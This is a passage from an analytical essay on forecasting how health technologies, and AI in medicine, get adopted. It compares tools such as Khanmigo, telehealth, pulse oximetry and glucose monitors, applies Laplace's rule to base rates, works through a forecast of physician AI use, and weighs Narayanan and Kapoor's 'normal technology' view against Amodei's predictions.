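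"Default" can mean different things in these cases. Khanmigo's window opened by default, but the student still had to do the work. The thermostat worked automatically, but the household could override it at any time and often had a reason to. Insulation works without anyone's help, and nobody gains by removing it. Pacemakers that send readings automatically require almost as little from the patient, although a clinician must still respond to the readings.

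The next table places the main cases on the levels of uptake used earlier.

| Tool | Tried | Used as intended | Measured result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free online courses | 48% of registrants opened the course (average course) | 3.1% of those who opened one finished (2017–18) | Learning not compared with a control group | Motivation and time |
| Khan Academy in 99 districts | Not reported | 4.7% practiced as recommended | 0.26 SD, only among the 4.7% | Class time and motivation |
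| Khanmigo in Tennessee | 96% sent a message | Median student wrote in 17% of sessions with a mistake | No clear gain beyond that from practice | Motivation |
| Smart thermostats in California | 73% installed one | About 1.7 overrides a day | No clear saving | Small benefit, less comfort |
| Building standards | No decision needed after construction | No repeated effort needed | Lower electricity use in the newest study | None for the resident |

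### What is peculiar to health care

The gap between having a tool and using it as intended also exists outside medicine. It appears with the online courses, the math software, Khanmigo and the thermostats, even though all of them were free to try and no professional rule prevented their use. These cases resemble fitness trackers and patient-held records more than alerts for doctors, because the person whose behavior has to change is a student or a householder rather than a paid professional. They are also well-known disappointments, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is.

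Dedicated staff and protected time seem to help across sectors as well. Coaching at Penda's clinics in Nairobi and lab supervisors in Uttar Pradesh both increased the use of software that was already in place. The Stanford study suggests that a helper may not be enough if nobody makes sure the session takes place.

Third parties pay for technology in all three sectors, but payment works differently in health care. School districts buy software for students, and 170 American energy providers subsidize smart thermostats. These payments generally cover the purchase, whether or not anyone uses the product. A medical insurer often pays for each visit or scan, so if it refuses to pay, even people who are eager to use a technology may be unable to. Medicare's old limits on telehealth kept patients in cities from using it, but no similar rule kept students from using Khanmigo.

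Medicine differs most clearly in its licensing and liability rules. Khan told Barshay that he did not regret releasing Khanmigo before knowing whether it was effective, because he was confident that it had done no harm. A company with an AI tool for diagnosing cancer would need a regulator's authorization before releasing it. Licensing and liability rules can delay a tool or keep a doctor in charge of its work, as in radiology. Relaxing them could make a large difference to a tool that reads scans, which requires nothing new of patients, but would do much less for an app that patients must open every day.

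## How to turn these cases into a forecast

Wearables, personal health records, telehealth and decision support can't show how often a working health technology fails to catch on, because they are on the list for their slow adoption. A base rate has to come from cases chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as every device that a medical journal called promising in 1995. Without such a sample, a forecaster can add some well-known successes to the list to see how much the choice of cases affects the answer.

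### Four technologies that caught on

In keyhole gallbladder surgery, the surgeon works through a few small cuts with a camera instead of one long cut. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually on the finger, that measures oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin. Anesthetists use it to monitor unconscious patients. A digital X-ray archive stores scans on a computer network instead of on film. A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor under the skin that reports sugar levels every few minutes, mainly for people with diabetes.

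| Technology | Ready | Routine | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery, US | 1988, first American operations | 1992, about 80% of gallbladder removals | 4 |
| Pulse oximetry during anesthesia, US | 1983, practical monitors on sale | 1990, required by the anesthesiologists' professional standards | 7 |
| Digital X-ray archives, England | 1993, a hospital in Baltimore opened almost without film | 2007, in every acute hospital trust | 14 |
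| Continuous glucose monitors, Americans with type 1 diabetes | 2006, sensors that showed readings live for several days | About 2020, over half of patients at specialist clinics | 14 |

These dates involve as much judgment as the earlier ones and may well be off by two or three years. Even so, two of the four successes, X-ray archives and glucose monitors, were slow, taking 14 years each. Tethered health records took only a year longer. They became widely available in 2007, and by 2022 more than half of American adults were looking at theirs. In 2010–2012, about 7% of patients in the T1D Exchange, a large American diabetes registry, wore a glucose monitor, so a 2012 list of stalled technologies could easily have included glucose monitors.

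### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple way to estimate a success rate from a few cases. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before seeing any cases. In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of failures never reduces the estimate to zero.

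If the four slow technologies all count as failures, the rule gives (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17%. Adding the four successes gives (4 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 50%. Another four successes would not be hard to find, and they would raise the estimate to 64%. So far, the estimate depends mostly on which cases the forecaster chooses.

The four slow cases don't support the 17% estimate. Someone looking for stalled technologies will find four whether 10% or 90% of technologies stall, so finding them is no evidence about the rate, and the estimate should stay at its starting value of 50%. The 50% from eight cases isn't evidence about the rate either, because it comes from picking four of each kind.

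The definition of success matters as much as the choice of cases. The next table shows how many of the same eight technologies count as successes under a strict definition and a loose one.

| Technology | Over half of intended users use it regularly within 10 years | Over half use it at least once a year by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wearables | No | No (41% of adults in 2024) |
| Personal health records | No | Yes (65% in 2024) |
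| Telehealth | No | No (23% of eligible Medicare patients) |
| Decision support | No | Yes (most hospital doctors follow an alert at some point) |
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery | Yes | Yes |
| Pulse oximetry | Yes | Yes |
| Digital X-ray archives | No | Yes |
| Continuous glucose monitors | No | Yes |
| Estimate from Laplace's rule | (2 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 30% | (6 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 70% |

Two of the four "stalled" technologies count as successes under the loose definition, and two of the four successes count as failures under the strict one. The entry for decision support is the most debatable, since following one alert a year is a very low threshold.

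Eight cases also leave a wide margin of error, so a forecaster can learn little from them about the next technology. On Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 10% and 55% under the strict definition, and between 45% and 90% under the loose one. These ranges are too narrow because the cases are not independent. Portals and medication alerts both came with the record systems that HITECH paid for, and the pandemic raised the use of both portals and telehealth. If the eight cases carry only as much information as four independent ones, the 90% range for an even split widens from 25%–75% to 19%–81%.

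### Comparing features instead of counting cases

The cases are useful for working out what a new technology would need to be widely used. Four features come up repeatedly: who pays, who has to make the effort, how much that person benefits, and whether the rules permit its use.

| Technology | Who paid | Whose effort, and how often | What the user noticed | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery | Insurers, much as for open surgery | Surgeon, mainly once, to learn it | Patients went home days sooner | Allowed |
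| Pulse oximetry | Hospital, once per monitor | Very little | Instant warning of low oxygen | Allowed, then required |
| Digital X-ray archives | Hospital or government | Staff, mainly once, to give up film | Images at once, none lost | Allowed |
| Continuous glucose monitors | Medicare only from 2017 | Patient, at each sensor change | Fewer finger pricks, warnings of low sugar | Until late 2016, US regulators wanted a finger prick before any treatment decision |
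| Wearables | Wearer | Wearer, daily | Little | Allowed |
| Personal health records | Provider or software company | Patient, at each log-in | Little if empty, more with test results | Allowed |
| Telehealth, before 2020 | Medicare only in narrow cases | Patients and clinic staff, at each visit | A saved trip | Restricted |
| Decision support | Hospital | Clinician, at each alert | Seldom anything | Allowed |

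All four successes had a benefit that somebody noticed within days. Effort alone does not distinguish them from the rest. Surgeons had to learn a difficult new operation, and early on some of them injured patients' bile ducts, but they only had to learn it once, and their patients soon asked for it. Telehealth also had a benefit that people noticed quickly, but most patients couldn't get it until the payment rules changed.

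Before assuming that a hospital will want a tool that works, a forecaster should find out how the hospital earns its income, as well as what the tool costs. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu, who develop clinical AI at Duke University, point out that AI can lose a hospital money when insurers pay for each service, because better care may mean fewer procedures and treatments. The same tool can make money if the hospital is paid for keeping patients well.

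A forecaster could count only the technologies that brought a quick, noticeable benefit and faced no barrier from payers or regulators. That leaves gallbladder surgery, oximetry and X-ray archives. All three succeeded by the loose definition, so Laplace's rule gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%, with a range of about 47% to 99%. However, anyone who fills in the table today knows how each case ended, and four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, twice the number of cases. The pattern makes sense and fits the trial evidence, but hindsight could easily explain part of it, so it is better used to adjust an estimate than to produce one.

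### Uptake, delay and health benefit are separate forecasts

Some of the successes improved patients' health less than their rapid spread suggests. In 1993, Jakob Møller and colleagues published a Danish trial of 20,802 surgical patients, some monitored with a pulse oximeter and some without. Staff spotted far more episodes of low oxygen with the device, but complications and deaths were about the same in both groups. By then, American anesthetists had been required to use it for three years. The device may still prevent deaths too rare for a trial of that size to detect.

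Keyhole surgery made each gallbladder operation safer, but it also led surgeons to operate more. Claudia Steiner and colleagues reported in 1994 that the rate of gallbladder removal in Maryland rose by 28% after the new method arrived. The risk of death per operation fell by a third, but the total number of deaths hardly changed.

A forecast also needs a separate estimate of delay. Half of the eight technologies passed the loose mark within 14 years, which is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary health technology, though again the eight were not chosen at random. Averaging only the technologies that passed the mark would give a shorter delay, because it would leave out wearables and telehealth, which have not passed it yet and may never do so.

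A single tool can also face different delays at different stages. Ercole's model of partial adoption implies that AI scribes will spread long before they let clinics see more patients. A doctor can learn to use one in only a few sessions, but the booking system and colleagues' schedules still follow the old pattern. England's 10-year health plan commits to a national rollout of scribes and relies on them to help meet a target of 2% productivity growth a year. Those gains may not come if doctors suspect that management will take all the time the scribes save.

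In the model, if enough of a clinic reorganizes, even for a while, reorganizing becomes easier and stays easier for the next attempt. If a technology stalled after such an attempt, that failure would be a reason to expect the second try to go better. England's two attempts at online records loosely fit this pattern, but Ercole assumes the effect and does not measure it.

### A worked forecast

A forecast is only useful if people can later agree on whether it came true. The following question has a date, a source and a number:

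*In the American Medical Association's first physician survey conducted in 2028, will at least 30% of respondents say they already use AI to help with diagnosis?*

The question is void if the association publishes no such survey by March 31, 2029, or drops the item. The share was 12% in 2024 and 17% in early 2026, so it needs to rise by another 13 points.

The same survey provides a reference class for a starting rate, because its uses of AI were not chosen for having stalled. Of the seven uses with figures for both 2024 and 2026, two (summaries of research and summaries of patients' charts) rose by at least 13 points. Laplace's rule gives a rate of (2 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 33%. The seven may not be typical, so a careful forecaster would count all 17 uses in the survey.

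Use for diagnosis grew by a factor of about 1.4 between the two surveys. If it grew by that factor once more, it would reach 24%, and if it did so twice, 34%. A 2028 survey will come two to three years after the last one, which is probably longer than the previous gap, so the trend alone suggests a figure around 30%.

**What physicians expect.** Among physicians who considered the task relevant to their work, 45% were using AI for it or expected to by the end of 2026. If 80% of all physicians consider it relevant, which is a guess, then 17% of all physicians already use AI for the task and another 19% expect to, for a total of 36%. To reach 30%, about two thirds of those who expect to start would have to do so. People often don't follow through on such plans, but these physicians have more than an extra year to do it.

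Payment is not a major obstacle to using AI for diagnosis, because a doctor can put a case to a general chatbot for little or nothing, and doing so takes little effort. The benefit is noticeable on a puzzling case but hardly at all on a routine one. Rules are a bigger obstacle, since the doctor remains liable for the diagnosis. Doctors must also be willing to change a decision, which has slowed the adoption of every earlier tool of this kind. But the models keep improving, and the line between looking up research and getting help with a diagnosis is blurry enough that some doctors may start reporting both uses.

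These considerations roughly cancel out, leaving a median forecast of about 31%. Because a single probability hides most of what a forecaster believes, it helps to answer for several thresholds:

| Share using AI to help with diagnosis in 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 20% | 93% |
| At least 30% | 55% |
| At least 40% | 20% |
| At least 50% | 7% |

The numbers are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably say 40% or 70% for the second row. The 55% should rise to about 80% if a survey in 2027 shows 25% or more, and fall to about 20% if the survey shows less than 20%.

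The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the answer is yes, a forecast of 55% scores 0.20, while a forecast of 17%, based on the four stalled technologies, scores 0.69. If the answer is no, the scores are 0.30 and 0.03. One question isn't enough to show which method is better, but twenty or thirty would start to show it.

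A forecast needs separate numbers for regular use and health benefit. About a third of doctors who adopted a scribe at five American institutions used it for at least half of their visits. If a similar share of the 31% use AI for diagnosis regularly, these regular users would make up about 10% of physicians.

For forecasts of health outcomes, the best starting points are the median gain of 3 patients per 1,000 from older decision support and the best estimate of 5 per 1,000 from the AI tool in Nairobi. If doctors who use AI see 30% of patients, and 5 in every 1,000 of those patients do better as a result, the gain across all patients is 1.5 per 1,000. A new trial of AI advice in ordinary primary care has perhaps an 80% chance of finding an absolute gain below one percentage point. Most such trials will be too small to distinguish a gain that size from zero, so the most likely headline is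 "no significant benefit", even if the benefit is real.

### The case for treating AI like earlier technologies

All of this assumes that AI will spread somewhat as earlier tools did. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that it will. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society through the usual stages, with large effects taking decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

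Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use a product, and the wider changes that let society benefit from it. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A game-playing program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers could not put unsafe cars on the road to gather data. In slides with the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

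One medical example is a program from the record-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did much worse in hospitals than Epic's own tests had suggested. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that the doctor already suspected an infection. Errors like this are hard to find without slow testing in real wards.

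The argument has a selection problem of its own. Electricity, computers and the internet were chosen because they changed the whole economy, and they are weak evidence of how long a hospital takes to adopt one program. The thesis is also hard to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) acknowledge that many readers find it almost tautological, and they regard it as a very weak claim. Few people would deny that benefits come from use and not from invention. People disagree about how long the steps from invention to benefit will take, and the original essay gives no probabilities.

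The guide offers one piece of evidence, a year-by-year prediction of AI up to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, published in 2021. His account of the technology was remarkably accurate, but his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. He is only one forecaster, but earlier forecasters could also be right about what a machine would do and wrong about how people would use it.

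More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on reform. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organizations will set the pace. They criticize those who treat an obstacle, such as slow clinical trials, as the end of the discussion, and would rather ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing. The possibility of such reforms makes the old base rates less reliable, because a rate measured under one set of rules may not hold under another. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan adds that the framework holds unless there is a sharp break, for example if AI begins to improve itself without human help.

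### The case against

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out the best-known opposing view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He counted those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he defined as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

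The forecast rests on Amodei's view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. If insight is scarce, millions of AI systems working tirelessly could plausibly make such discoveries ten times as fast.

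Amodei lists several limits on progress, including the speed of experiments, missing data, laws, and people's willingness to change their habits, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of his essay but argues that human failings, institutions and laws will slow progress more than he expects.

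Amodei has since made a bolder forecast. In a video transcribed in Reece's *Disease relics* (2026), he says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable in Less Than 10 Years* (2026), the video was part of Anthropic's pitch to investors before its stock market listing, which is a reason for caution. In the 2024 essay, he allowed that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and for heart disease he predicted only better treatment.

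### Drug discovery

Amodei argues in his essay that drugs take too long to develop, but that once they exist, doctors generally prescribe them and patients generally take them. If so, forecasts for drug discovery should be based on the record of past drugs rather than that of portals and telehealth. This is largely right, because a doctor who prescribes a better pill works much as before, and insurers and pharmacies already have a way to handle it.

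The relevant obstacle is the clinical trial. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European approval process. At that pace, a drug would have to enter the process by about 2029 to reach patients by late 2036, when his decade ends. He has also speculated in an interview that trials might come to take one year. The forecast depends heavily on which figure is more accurate.

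Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well improve on that. But researchers still have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them.

Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats without ovaries are an unusually good animal model of the disease, and 83.7% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development, even though better prediction should have attracted investment. This is because a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years until enough of them break a bone, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Raising the success rate to 100% would cut the final-stage cost of each successful drug by only 16%.

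Amodei's strongest reply is that AI may produce drugs that work much better, not just drugs that are more likely to work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that prevented twice as many fractures would need a trial of about 4,000 people instead of 16,000. This would make the trial much cheaper but shorten it less, because fractures would take just as long to occur. Trials for aging or early Alzheimer's could still take many years unless regulators accept an earlier sign of benefit, such as a blood test. Teslo notes that it took 12 years to get bone density qualified as such a measure for osteoporosis, mostly because of scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process.

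By mid-2026 the two sides had moved closer together. Amodei warned that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload" the system for approving drugs, and he asked regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI simulations in place of some tests. Kapoor and colleagues want research on much the same thing. The two sides still disagree about how fast institutions can change. Medicare's record of postponed deadlines and repeated extensions is relevant to that question, but the record of patient portals is not.

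When a disease needs daily treatment, approval of a drug also does not ensure that patients will take it consistently. Cheap, effective pills for high blood pressure have existed for decades, but the World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that only about half of patients in rich countries take long-term medicines as prescribed. An injection that lasted a year would avoid most of this problem, whereas even a very well-designed new daily pill would not.

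### Care delivery and the effort AI could remove

In care delivery, the best argument against using the old cases to forecast AI's uptake is that AI could do the work that made people give up on earlier tools. AI scribes already do this work for clinical notes. The table applies this argument to earlier tools that disappointed.

| Tool | Work that put people off | Could AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain program | Five minutes of data entry per patient | Largely, by reading the notes |
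| HealthSpace | Typing in one's own health data | Largely, if providers share their records |
| Heart failure monitoring | Staff responding to readings day and night | Partly; it could call patients and sort readings, but a clinician would still have to change the drugs |
| Medication alerts | Reading each warning and reconsidering the order | Only if hospitals let software change the order |
| Activity trackers | Walking more | No |

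The failures of the first two are poor guides to what a modern version would achieve. A health record that fills itself in, for example, is a different product from an empty one. But automating data entry leaves the other reasons for low use in place. The abdominal pain program was also less accurate away from the hospital that built it, and patients still need a reason to open a health record, even a full one.

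A forecast of AI in medicine has to account for patients, who must take the pill or go for the walk no matter how capable the software is, and for insurers, who may not pay for a diagnosis that no doctor has signed. The blogger theahura (2026) leaves both out in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, only better. That may be nearly true of office work.

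A stronger version of the argument is that AI could provide the personal attention that made the better programs work. Prompt calls from staff kept patients in the successful German heart failure trial sending their readings, and coaching helped clinicians in Nairobi heed more warnings. Such services spread slowly partly because nurses and coaches are expensive, whereas software could call every patient every day at very low cost. In his essay, Amodei imagines an AI coach that helps people stick to treatment.

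The best reason for doubt comes from schools. Students made little use of Khanmigo, while a supervisor in the room got Indian students to practice far more. People may respond to a nurse partly because they don't want to let her down. But a heart patient has more at stake than a student, and a phone call is harder to ignore than a chat window. A trial of the German service would test this directly if AI made half of the calls and nurses made the rest. If patients responded equally well to both, forecasters should give the old record of remote monitoring much less weight.
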